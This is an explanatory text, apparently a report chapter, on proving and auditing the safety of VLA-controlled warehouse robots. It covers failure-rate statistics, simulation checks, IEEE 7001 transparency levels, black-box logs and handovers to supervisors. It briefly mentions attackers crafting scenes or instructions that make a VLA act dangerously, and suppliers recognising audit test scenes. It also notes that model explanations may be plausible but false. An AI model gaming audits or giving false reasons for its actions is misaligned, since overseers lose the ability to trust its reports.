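Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the injury rate is no higher than one per million hours, the firm needs 3 million injury-free hours. Its 100 robots run 400,000 hours a year, so this takes 7.5 years. After one injury-free year, the upper limit is still 7.5 injuries per million hours, or three a year in this fleet.

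An injury during that time doesn't prove that the fleet is over the limit, but it lengthens the wait:

| Injuries so far | Robot-hours needed | Years for the warehouse fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 11.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 15.7 |

Even a fleet whose true injury rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of at least one injury in 3 million hours.

The calculation also assumes that all hours are alike and that every injury is reported. Three million hours on the day shift are weak evidence about the night shift, when cleaners kneel in the aisles. If workers report only half the injuries, the upper limit doubles to $6/T$ and the firm has to wait 15 years. A software update during that time may make the earlier hours irrelevant.

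For separate trials, such as emergency stops, the equivalent formula for $n$ trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. The Siemens humanoid made twelve stops without falling, so $p$ is 22%. Showing that it falls in fewer than one stop in 1,000 would take about 3,000 stops without a fall.

The Tallinn delivery robots had crossed their junction successfully more than 4,000 times. If there were no failures in 4,000 crossings, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 1,300. But if only 100 of those crossings took place in the dark with the billboard lit, the upper limit for those conditions would be about one in 33.

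### Proving safety in every scenario or on average

He and colleagues distinguish two things a developer might try to prove. The stricter claim covers every scenario $s$ in the robot's environment:

$$\forall s \in \text{Env}: \text{ the system is safe in } s$$

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a machine is safe in every scenario. Engineers can sometimes prove such a claim for a simple machine in simple surroundings. For a robot with a large learned model, the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, such as posture, lighting and load. The time needed to verify a neural network can also grow exponentially with its size. Engineers can simplify the calculation by assuming the worst wherever they are unsure, but the resulting robot may be too restricted to be useful.

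He and colleagues therefore prefer the weaker claim that the expected risk stays below a threshold $\theta$. The firm could know that its robots fail to detect a person lying under a shelf and still meet the threshold, because people rarely lie there. So the firm may also want a rule that it must fix any dangerous failure it knows about.

They describe two ways to prove the weaker claim. One relies on an intermediate model, a simplified mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, such as a control barrier function or a diagram of possible states and the transitions between them. Developers then use random samples to show that the description holds with high probability. If they fix a condition beforehand and 3,000 random scenarios all satisfy it, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 violates it. The difficulty is choosing the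 assumptions, such as how suddenly a worker can change direction. Narrow assumptions leave out unusual cases, and very broad ones give a risk limit too high to be useful.

The other way is to estimate the risk directly from samples. Developers draw scenarios in roughly the proportions found in use, run the robot in each and count the failures. They can also extrapolate from near misses with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest or smallest values in a set. Road-safety researchers measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, and a gap below zero means a crash. They can estimate how often crashes happen by fitting a curve to the shortest gaps, without waiting for a crash.

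The warehouse robots could similarly log their smallest distance to a person on each shift. He and colleagues warn that the theory's assumptions often don't hold in practice and that errors in fitting the curve affect the result. The log would also omit near misses with people the scanner doesn't detect.

He and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Developers prove safety for a set of well-understood scenarios, called $\Omega$, and use statistics only for the rest. Suppose the limit is one failure per million trips through an aisle, and the proof covers 99% of trips. The robot may then fail in up to one in 10,000 of the remaining trips, because

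$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

By the rule of three, developers can show this with 30,000 failure-free random trips instead of 3 million. But the proof and the 99% figure both have to be right. If $\Omega$ covers only 95% of trips, the same tests support only a limit five times higher.

### The unknown mix of scenarios

A failure rate from tests can be wrong for three reasons, and He and colleagues add an allowance for each:

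$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f(s_i) + \Delta_f + \Delta_E + \Delta_P < \theta$$

The sum is the failure rate in $n$ test scenarios.

- $\Delta_f$ allows for the robot behaving differently in the test and in use, for example because the simulated brakes are too good.
- $\Delta_E$ allows for chance, because the developers ran only $n$ scenarios.
- $\Delta_P$ allows for the test scenarios occurring in the wrong proportions.

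More test runs reduce $\Delta_E$, and a better simulator reduces $\Delta_f$. The third allowance is the weak point of the approach, because developers have only an estimate of the real distribution of scenarios $P$.

Suppose the warehouse engineers assume that a robot passes a cleaner lying partly under a shelf once in 100,000 trips and hits the cleaner one time in ten, which makes one collision per million trips. If cleaners actually work this way ten times as often, the true rate is one collision per 100,000 trips. Simulating a billion trips under the original assumption would give a precise estimate, but it would still be ten times too low.

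He and colleagues suggest a bound on $\Delta_P$ based on the largest difference between the estimated distribution and the real one. This bound is hard to apply because finding the largest difference requires knowing the real distribution. They acknowledge that this difference is likely to involve rare, dangerous events, about which developers have the least data. Their paper is a roadmap, and they don't carry out such a proof for any particular robot.

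People's movements are easier to estimate in a warehouse than in homes. A firm can record every shift for a month and count how often people kneel, reach or step out from behind shelves. A maker of household robots would have to estimate the same things for a million families. In either place, people can behave differently once the robots arrive, so earlier recordings may no longer apply.

### Sampling rare events

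Random simulation wastes most of its runs on trips during which nothing happens. With importance sampling, developers make dangerous scenarios more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. Each result gets a weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i)\,\frac{\hat p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of a scenario in use, and $q$ is its probability in the simulation.

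Suppose a worker steps out from behind a shelf just ahead of the robot in one trip out of 10,000. The engineers simulate 10,000 trips and make this happen in half of them, so each of these trips gets a weight of

$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/2} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

If ten of them end in a collision and no other trips do, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = \frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}$$

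or one collision in 5 million trips. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would have to simulate 5 million trips on average to see even one.

Developers of self-driving cars have used this method, and He and colleagues want to extend it to other robots. It saves computing time, but the accuracy of the result depends on the estimate that a worker steps out once in 10,000 trips. The method can also miss dangers that the engineers didn't think to make more common.

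Engineers can find some of these with an automated search, in which a program keeps changing the scene to make the robot's safety margin smaller. It might move the worker, dim the lights and delay a sensor message until the robot hits something. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping the failures by cause, because 500 collisions may all come from the same delayed message. The search helps engineers repair the robot, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the program selects for dangerous scenes.

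### Checking the simulator

Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from simulation, including 15 of the 17 safety benchmarks in a table by Li and colleagues, which run only in simulation. A simulator has to be realistic in the respects that matter for the claim it is used to support, not just in its images. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what developers need to check against the real world: physics, sensors, contact, delays, human behaviour and equipment failures. Simulated people are especially doubtful because they usually follow a script, whereas a real picker may step aside for the robot in the first week and expect it to stop for her by the tenth.

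The most direct check is to run the same trials in the real world and in the simulator. Suppose the engineers drive the robot toward a moving dummy 100 times and repeat every trial in the simulator. Five real trials end in a collision, and the simulator predicts two of these and no others. It is right in 97 of the 100 trials but misses three of the five collisions. For a safety claim, agreement in the dangerous trials matters far more than the overall figure.

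The engineers could correct for this by multiplying simulated collision rates by 2.5, the ratio of real to simulated collisions. He and colleagues mention a more refined version, in which developers weight the simulated results using what they learned from all the tests. But with only five collisions, the right factor could easily be much higher, and it may also differ on a wet floor or with a heavier load.

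Simulators can be wrong about easy cases too, as Long's team found when a real humanoid failed some of its easiest stops. Developers therefore need to repeat the hard simulated trials and a sample of the easy ones on the real robot.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A property holds in every case that the mathematical model covers | The model may leave out something, such as a worn brake or an undetected person |
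| Simulation | How the robot behaves in very many scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage | Errors in the simulated physics, sensors and people; the wrong mix of scenarios |
| Fault injection | Whether the robot detects a fault and responds safely | Faults and combinations nobody tried; how often faults occur |
| Physical trials | How the real robot brakes, grips and makes contact | Small numbers; staged scenes; no deliberate danger to people |
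| Field records | What happens in real use, including wear and changing habits | Few serious events; missing reports; only the conditions that occurred |

Tests of the AEGIS safety layer showed that collisions can happen even when a proof is correct. A proof is most useful when engineers can check its assumptions, as they can for the program that decides when to brake.

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault, such as a sensor error, a delayed message, a weakened motor, a drained battery or an overheated computer. The Siemens researchers did this when they cut their humanoid's connection. Testers should record whether the robot detected the fault, how long it took and what it did next. Fault injection is valuable for the warehouse robot because many of its safeguards almost never act in normal operation, so a year without incidents wouldn't show that one had stopped working.

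Physical trials are essential for anything that depends on the robot's body. A simulator may accurately predict the arm's path but poorly predict how hard the arm presses on a soft object. Some faults, such as sensor drift or gradual joint wear, also appear only in long runs. Dangerous trials need dummies, which may differ from people in important ways, as the upright kneeling dummy did.

Field records are the only evidence in the table that comes from the robots' actual work, but they can still mislead. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a record without harm may be due to little use, unusually cautious use or luck. If the supervisor kept the robots out of busy aisles during the first year, the injury record doesn't apply to those aisles.

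### Deciding before the injury data exist

The firm can't wait 7.5 years before using the robots, because hours without harm accumulate only while the robots are in use. Before launch, it has to rely on evidence about separate safeguards.

Suppose the fleet encounters a kneeling cleaner 1,600 times a year, and the firm allows at most 0.04 serious injuries a year from these encounters, a tenth of its total limit. If every collision caused a serious injury, the robots could hit the cleaner in at most one in 40,000 encounters. To show this directly, the engineers would need about 120,000 trials without a collision.

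With two safeguards they could need far fewer. The warehouse software closes an aisle to robots while a cleaner works in it, and the laser scanner stops any robot that enters anyway. If each safeguard passes 600 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. If the two fail independently, then both fail in fewer than

$$0.005 \times 0.005 = \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

of the encounters. The confidence in this result is at least 90%, since either of the two upper limits could be wrong. The engineers have replaced 120,000 trials with 1,200, but they now depend on the claim of independence. That claim could fail if a cleaner kneeling in aisle 6 reaches under the shelf into aisle 7. The software has closed only aisle 6, and her arm lies below the scanner's beam, so both safeguards fail at once.

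A pilot with a few robots is a sensible next step, although it can't prove much about injuries. Ten robots running for a year log 40,000 hours, and even if nobody gets hurt, the upper limit is still 75 serious injuries per million hours. The pilot is better at measuring frequent events, such as how often people kneel in the aisles, how often the scanner stops a robot and how often the safety filter has to correct the VLA's output. These measurements improve the estimated mix of scenarios, which simulation can't do. Before the firm brings in the other 90 robots, the engineers can rerun their simulations with the measured proportions and add the scenes they had not expected.

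## Records and access for auditors and investigators

The maker and the warehouse firm know far more about the robots than anyone who has to check their work. An assessor who doubts the claim about the kneeling cleaner needs the raw data from the brake tests as well as the finished assurance case. An investigator also needs to know what a particular robot did in the seconds before an accident.

Outsiders may ask for documents on how people designed, trained and tested the robot. They may also ask for records of what it sensed and did at a given moment, or for an explanation of why it did so. A maker can be strong on one of these and weak on another. For example, a robot with excellent test reports may keep no log.

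*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of robotaxis that keep failing to yield in certain places. To find out whether biased training data contributed, investigators may need to learn which data the developers added or changed and why, information that a log from the car can't contain.

### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE (2021), sets out testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Its scope includes robots, chatbots, machine learning and training data. It specifies what a developer must provide but not how to build it.

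Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe in *IEEE P7001* the draft transparency standard they helped to write. It has separate scales for five groups: users; the public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. An assessor awards a level after checking that the feature it requires is present.

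For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it:

| Level | What the robot or its maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also contains high-level decisions |
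| 4 | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The scale for certifiers starts with documents, including a technical specification, that show how the maker checked the system. In the drafters' examples, a description of the system and its validation meets level 2, and a simulation model of the robot meets level 3. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the maker's tests. If the system learns, these levels also cover the contents and source of its training data.

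A robot complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a claim of compliance may mean only that the robot comes with a user manual. The standard's drafters call that claim misleading on its own and want makers to report a level for every group.

They also consider an imaginary vacuum robot for hospitals. It needs level 3 for accident investigators but not levels 4 and 5, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, the warehouse robot does need levels 4 and 5. Level 5 mainly takes effort. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes suitable tools, such as a slider for moving through the recording and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture. Level 4 is much harder, because a VLA has no list of reasons for engineers to copy into the log.

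### The ethical black box

There was no logging standard for robots in general that a maker could follow to reach level 3. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed a robot flight recorder called an "ethical black box" in 2017, because they considered it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but left open what the device should record, how often, over what period and how to protect people's privacy.

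Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a first draft specification, version 0.1, for comment. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The size of a recorder's memory determines how long people have to report an incident before the data is lost. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. A warehouse worker who has just jumped out of a robot's way will need longer than 30 seconds to find a supervisor, but with 25 hours she can report the incident at the end of her shift.

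The draft has fields for the demanded and actual position of each motor, sensor readings, camera images, sound, spoken or typed commands, and a decision code with a reason, such as "obstacle detected". Almost all of these are optional. A robot record containing only its own size, the times and a checksum would comply, as would a log without the robot's version number.

The default intervals are also too long for the warehouse robot. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. At top speed, the robot would travel 3 metres between motor records and 15 metres between images. It takes 1.4 seconds to react and brake to a standstill, so an entire emergency stop could happen between two motor records.

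Storage is no obstacle to recording more often. The sample image in the draft takes up 307,200 bytes. At ten images a second for 25 hours, one camera would produce

$$10 \times 90{,}000 \times 307{,}200 \text{ bytes} \approx 276 \text{ gigabytes}$$

which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive.

Winfield and Jirotka's RoboTIPS project has tried out investigations on staged accidents. Winfield (2022) found it puzzling that almost nobody had researched how to investigate robot accidents. According to RoboTIPS, the team rehearsed an accident with a care robot called Pepper in April 2022, partly to find out how much of the contact between people and robots a log has to cover. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later exercise in which a volunteer wearing a powered exoskeleton had a mock accident. Other volunteers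 interviewed the wearer and witnesses, then considered the testimony alongside the log. Because the organisers know what happened in a staged accident, they can compare it with the investigators' conclusions.

### What a usable log contains

Stanford Law School lists items that a log for Physical AI may need, including the action a model proposed and what the safety layer did with it. Adapted to the warehouse robot, a full log would contain:

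| Entry | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the VLA, filter, safety controller and map; gripper and settings | Whether the robot matched the configuration in the assurance case |
| The instruction | What task the robot was doing |
| Sensor data as each component received them, with the time of measurement | Whether a person was visible, and how old the data were |
| Every action the VLA proposed | What the robot would have done without a filter |
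| The filter's decision on each proposal, with the rule and the measured values | Whether the filter was right to pass, change or block it |
| The command sent to the motors and the measured motion | Whether the motors and brakes worked as expected |
| Stops, human interventions and restarts | Who or what stopped the robot, and who restarted it |
| Gaps in the recording | Whether something is missing |

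The ethical black box draft has no dedicated field for a blocked action. If the filter blocks a dangerous proposal before it becomes a motor command, a log of motor commands will not include it. A maker could record blocked actions in one of the draft's free fields, but another company's software might not be able to interpret them.

Engineers can't reliably recover a missing proposal by running the VLA again. The model samples from a range of possible actions, so it may produce a different one the second time, and the supplier may have replaced that version of the model in the meantime.

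All the components also need a common clock. Suppose the VLA proposes a stop 0.1 seconds before the safety controller triggers one, but the VLA's clock is 0.3 seconds fast. The log then places the proposal 0.2 seconds after the stop, and the VLA seems to have reacted too late. The ethical black box stores both its own time and the robot's, which helps investigators correct for any difference between them.

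The sample log in the draft shows how confusing a wrong time stamp can be. A "Run" command appears between entries for 38 and 40 seconds past the minute, but it is stamped 27.1 seconds, the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is presumably a copying error, but in a real investigation somebody would have to find out whether a worker had given both orders at once.

Investigators must also be able to trust that nobody has edited the log. The draft protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. This reveals accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for software agents, seals each run and produces a signed copy for auditors, in line with existing standards for signatures and trusted time stamps. The same approach would suit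 robots. A seal can show that a file has not changed since someone sealed it, but not that the file was complete.

### One near miss, reconstructed twice

A picker crouches at the bottom shelf, beside the path of a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second. The laser scanner can't distinguish him from the boxes around him. When the robot is 1.5 metres away, he steps back into its path, and the safety controller stops the robot 0.3 metres from him. He is unhurt and reports the incident after his shift.

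In the first version, the log contains camera images, scanner distances, motor commands and measured speeds. The picker is clearly visible in the images from 4.5 metres away, but the motor commands stay at full speed straight ahead until the safety controller intervenes. Investigators reasonably conclude that the VLA did not respond to him, and they recommend training it on more images of crouching people.

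In the second version, the log also contains the VLA's proposals and the filter's decisions:

| Time | Distance to the picker | VLA proposes | Filter | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.5 m | Straight on | Passes it | Drives straight on at 1.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 3.75 m | Turn left | Blocks the turn | Drives straight on at 1.5 m/s |
| 1.9 s | 1.65 m | Turn left | Blocks the turn | Drives straight on at 1.5 m/s |
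| 2.0 s | 1.5 m | Turn left | Overruled by the safety controller | Starts to stop |
| 3.4 s | 0.3 m | | | Stands still |

The VLA proposes ten actions a second, and the filter blocked 15 turns in a row, over about 1.5 seconds. It blocked them because of a pallet on the left, but it was using a position for the pallet that was 40 seconds old. The camera images show that the pallet was already gone. The filter made the smallest change that satisfied its rule, so it removed each turn but left the speed unchanged.

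To fix this, the engineers need to limit the age of the filter's data, because more training images would not have helped. They could also make the robot slow down whenever the filter repeatedly blocks the same proposal. They can then search the logs of the other 99 robots for similar series of blocked turns. Some of these probably happened next to people who did not step back, so nobody reported them.

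### Whether to believe an explanation

The fuller log shows that the VLA proposed a turn, but not that it did so because of the picker. A bucket next to him might have prompted the turn, or the VLA might have learned it from demonstrators who usually drove on the left. IEEE 7001 includes a "why did you just do that?" function in its scale for users. If asked about the turn, the robot might answer, "I was giving the worker more room." How much an auditor can rely on this answer depends on how the software produced it.

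Benjumea and colleagues wrote a simple program with explicit rules for stopping a robot near obstacles. If the program reports that it stopped the robot because an obstacle was within 5 cm, that condition did trigger the stop, although the distance measurement may have been wrong.

The AEGIS safety layer uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle, and its filter corrects the arm based partly on that identification, so a wrong identification can explain a collision. The separate judge in the HazardArena study only allowed or stopped actions that the VLA had planned. Its verdict explains why the arm held still, but not why the VLA proposed the action.

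When a VLA writes out a plan before it moves, the plan may influence the movement, but the network also receives the camera images and can act on something in them that the plan doesn't mention. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is weaker evidence than the plan, because the model can produce a plausible account of the scene without any information about what happened inside the VLA.

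Correct behaviour doesn't prove that a robot acted for the reason it gave. A robot that refuses to put a power bank on a stove may say, "This could start a fire," when it refused only because the kitchen resembled one in its training data.

Interpretability methods are meant to show what happens inside the network instead. A common one produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the picker is highlighted, his pixels probably affected the output, but the map does not show whether the network treated him as a person or as just another obstacle.

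*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes existing explanation methods as an incomplete solution for investigating robot accidents. In its example, a warehouse robot stops unexpectedly and a worker walks into it. The robot's neural network processed the sensor data through millions of parameters, and nobody preserved the chain of evidence that led to the stop.

An auditor can test a robot's explanation by changing the thing it mentions. Suppose the engineers take 50 recorded scenes in which the VLA turned away from a crouching picker, remove the picker from the images and run the same version again. If the VLA still turns in 46 of them, the picker was not necessary for those turns, and the explanation is misleading as a general account. If it turns in only three, the picker probably mattered in these scenes.

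If the picker and the bucket would each have been enough to cause the turn, removing only the picker changes nothing, so the engineers should also try removing only the bucket, and then both. An edited image can also affect the model just because it looks unnatural. Repeating some trials with a real person and a real empty aisle would help rule this out.

An auditor can use an untested explanation to decide what to investigate, but not as evidence that the robot is safe. If the explanation holds up in testing, she may rely on it for the same version of the model and similar scenes. Even then, a finding that "the robot usually turns because of people" doesn't show how often it fails to turn.

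Winfield and colleagues report that the IEEE 7001 drafters disagreed about whether explanations were desirable, since they add interpretation that may contain errors or bias. They also cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. The draft defines transparency as honest information, so a log full of plausible but false reasons should not earn level 4, but an assessor who only checks that the log has a field for reasons could easily award that level.

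### Access to the model and the site

To run such tests, the auditor needs the VLA or at least its outputs. The supplier may refuse because a rival could copy the model if it leaked. It may also refuse for security reasons. Perlo and colleagues warn that attackers could design a scene or an instruction that makes a VLA do something dangerous. Inside knowledge of the model might make this easier. These are good reasons to restrict who sees the details, but an assessor needs more than the supplier's word to check a claim about the model.

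*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the assessor sends test data to the AI system through an interface and receives its decisions, so the model can stay on the supplier's computers. The assessor can compare systems by standard measures, and the authorities could require a closer examination if the results raise suspicion.

For the warehouse, the assessor could send 3,000 recorded scenes and check what the VLA proposes in each. She could also send the images from the near miss. If the model almost never proposes a left turn for those images, either the supplier has connected a different version or the log is wrong. However, the interface tests the model without the brakes, and a supplier could recognise the test scenes and prepare for them.

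The auditor doesn't need equal access to every part of the robot. The warehouse robot's strongest guarantees depend on the laser scanner and the safety controller, which are simpler than the VLA and probably contain fewer valuable secrets. Benjumea and colleagues have published all the code for their system, including the safety program. The maker of the warehouse robot could similarly give the auditor full access to the safety controller, and access to the VLA only through an interface. This seems best where a simple safety controller can stop the robot. It would not work for a walking humanoid, which needs its commercially valuable balancing software to stop safely.

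Auditors and investigators also need access to the site, because an interface can't reproduce wet floors or the way people work at night. Stanford Law School recommends that, before deploying a robot, the companies involved agree on testing access, documentation, keeping evidence and cooperating after incidents. In the warehouse, the contract should also oblige the supplier to keep every VLA version it has delivered. Otherwise, investigators may have a complete log of the near miss but be unable to test the model that was running.

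### Recordings in people's homes

A log good enough to reconstruct an accident also records the people nearby in detail. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can observe much more than a fixed camera. The robot may also collect data for training future models without the informed consent of the people it films. The ethical black box draft has fields for camera images and sound but no rules about who may access them.

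The imaginary hospital vacuum robot avoids the problem because its log contains no personal data. Keeping personal data out of a VLA's log is harder because the model's main input is camera images. Blurring faces would protect people, but engineers rerunning the model would then be giving it different input from the original. The maker could keep an encrypted original for investigators and give everyone else a blurred copy.

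Overwriting also protects privacy, because most recordings disappear within a day or so. The robot could keep only the minutes around an emergency stop, a collision or a complaint. It would then lose recordings of incidents that it didn't detect and nobody noticed, such as passing very close to a sleeping child. That loss is probably acceptable in a home, but a warehouse has more reason to keep longer records, provided the firm can't use them to monitor how fast people work.

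A robot's owner and a person it injures may want different things. For example, if a household robot knocks over a visitor, the owner may not want anyone to see the recording. If she controls the log, she only has to wait until the robot overwrites it. The robot should therefore lock the recording automatically after a collision, and an independent investigator should be able to obtain it without the owner's permission.

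## What operators and bystanders need

Logs help investigators after an accident, but a picker in the aisle and the supervisor at her screen need information while they can still act on it. Rachman and colleagues write that people can use a robot only if they can predict its behaviour. For the warehouse robot, this comes down to five things:

| What people need to know | On the supervisor's screen | Beside the robot |
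|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | Order, load, and how long it has stood still | Visible load; a light for "working" or "fault" |
| What it will do next | Planned route | An early move to one side; a spoken "turning left" |
| What it cannot do | "Cannot identify the object ahead" | An hour's briefing, with examples |
| Whether it is in a reduced mode | "Long-range scanner off, top speed 0.4 m/s" | A "slow mode" display |
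| Who is in control | "You have had control since 14:02" | A "remote control" display |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a reduced mode needs its own stated limits, because people may otherwise treat it as normal operation at a lower speed. The survey also warns that if it is unclear whether the person or the machine is in control, each may wait for the other to act.

### The steps of a handover

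Suppose plastic wrap hangs from a pallet into the aisle, and the robot needs a person to decide whether it may push through. A handover has five steps, and each can fail:

1. Detection: the software recognises that it can't handle the scene. If the VLA mistakes the wrap for empty space, nobody receives an alert.
2. Alert: a message reaches the supervisor and she notices it.
3. Understanding: she works out which robot it is, what is around it and how much time she has.
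4. Decision: she chooses between pushing through, reversing and sending a colleague.
5. Action: her command travels back and the robot carries it out.

Most measurements of how long people take to take over come from cars that drive themselves until they need the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. This excludes detection before the request and the braking itself. One analysis it cites covers 520 cases from earlier studies, in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) gives 2.63 seconds for an expected takeover and 3.55 for an unexpected one, but it calculates the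 second figure by multiplying the first by 1.35.

If a supervisor reacted as quickly as these drivers, the warehouse robot would travel this far at 1.5 metres per second before it stood still:

| Who reacts | Response time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | 0.2 s | 1.2 m |
| Driver, average of the studies | 2.72 s | 5.3 m |
| Driver, unexpected takeover | 3.55 s | 6.5 m |
| Driver, slowest mean in the studies | 19.79 s | 30.9 m |

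The last distance is longer than the whole aisle. A minority of drivers also take much longer than the average. A supervisor may well be slower than a driver, since she isn't sitting in the robot and may be dealing with another one.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, because its quality also depends on mental load and on how well the driver understands the situation. Giving people more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

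Unlike a car on a motorway, the warehouse robot can stop and wait for help. It should therefore stop before alerting the supervisor, who can then take a minute to understand the scene without putting anyone at risk.

### Which hazards leave time for a person

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection on the robot. It leaves ambiguous orders, permissions, the choice of recovery and other weighty decisions to people, provided there is enough time. For the robots in the earlier examples, the division looks like this:

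| Hazard | Time before harm | What should deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on a hand 5 cm away, at 0.11 m/s | 0.5 s | Limits on speed and force |
| A humanoid starts to fall | Little more than 0.4 s | Fall software and a barrier |
| A worker steps out 1 m ahead of the robot | 0.7 s | An automatic speed limit before the gap |
| A cleaner kneels 2 m ahead of the robot | 1.3 s | Scanner and safety controller |
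| A box sticks out over the edge of a shelf | Perhaps a minute | Anyone who notices it |
| A stopped robot blocks a fire exit | Until the next fire | The supervisor |
| Somebody wants to restart a jammed robot | No limit | The supervisor, after checking the area |

The supervisor has even less time than the table shows to stop the robot before it reaches the kneeling cleaner. The robot needs 1.2 of the 2 metres to stop, so the supervisor would have to press the button within about half a second.

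### Lights, speech and the robot's path

Someone walking toward a robot mainly wants to know where it will go next. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people ten short videos each of a four-legged robot and asked them to predict its next action.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning into a turn | 44% |
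| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text on a display | 88% |

There were six possible answers, so people who saw no signal did no better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. A robot that gives no signal can therefore be more dangerous than it appears, because people act on wrong predictions without hesitating. The high scores for text and speech are less surprising, since a display that reads "turning left" states the answer. The videos also used an enlarged display.

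People understand a robot's signals less well in person than online. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot with 97 people online and 139 visitors to a museum in Munich. The robot signalled with either a strip of lights or a small humanoid mounted on top that looked, pointed and spoke. People interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online and 35% in the museum. Across both settings, 33% recognised that the lights announced a turn, and 77% recognised the humanoid's turn signal. Participants didn't have to give the direction of the turn, so some of those who recognised it may not have known which way to step. When an obstacle blocked the robot, however, 77% understood from a red light that something was wrong, compared with 54% from the humanoid's gestures and speech.

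A robot can also show its intention by the path it takes, which engineers call legible motion. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model a pedestrian's belief that the robot will pass on the left as

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{-C_L/\lambda}}{e^{-C_L/\lambda} + e^{-C_R/\lambda}}$$

Here $C_L$ and $C_R$ measure how poorly the robot's movement so far fits a pass on the left or the right, and $\lambda$ is higher for a more distracted pedestrian. If $C_R$ exceeds $C_L$ by 2, an attentive pedestrian with $\lambda = 1$ is 88% sure that the robot will pass on the left, while a distracted one with $\lambda = 4$ is 62% sure. The robot would have to move aside earlier or further to raise the difference to 8, which would make the distracted pedestrian 88% sure as well.

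In one study, 45 people walked back and forth in a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came toward them. Each person met five versions of the robot's software. One version emphasised the robot's destination, and another predicted which side the person would choose and clearly moved to the other. People rated the second version as more competent (5.66 against 4.62 on a nine-point scale) and changed speed less abruptly around it. But they gave similar answers for all five versions when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians to walk smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

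The robot in the hallway moved at only 0.33 metres per second, and the participants in the first study averaged 22 years old. The warehouse firm should still have its robots move to one side early, as the hallway robot did, because this costs little and needs no explanation. It could add a red light for faults and speech for the occasional complicated message.

Any turn signal has to follow the command that reaches the motors. In the near miss with the crouching picker, the VLA proposed a left turn 15 times in a row while the filter kept the robot going straight. A signal based on the VLA's proposals would have wrongly indicated that the robot was about to turn away from him.

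### One supervisor for a hundred robots

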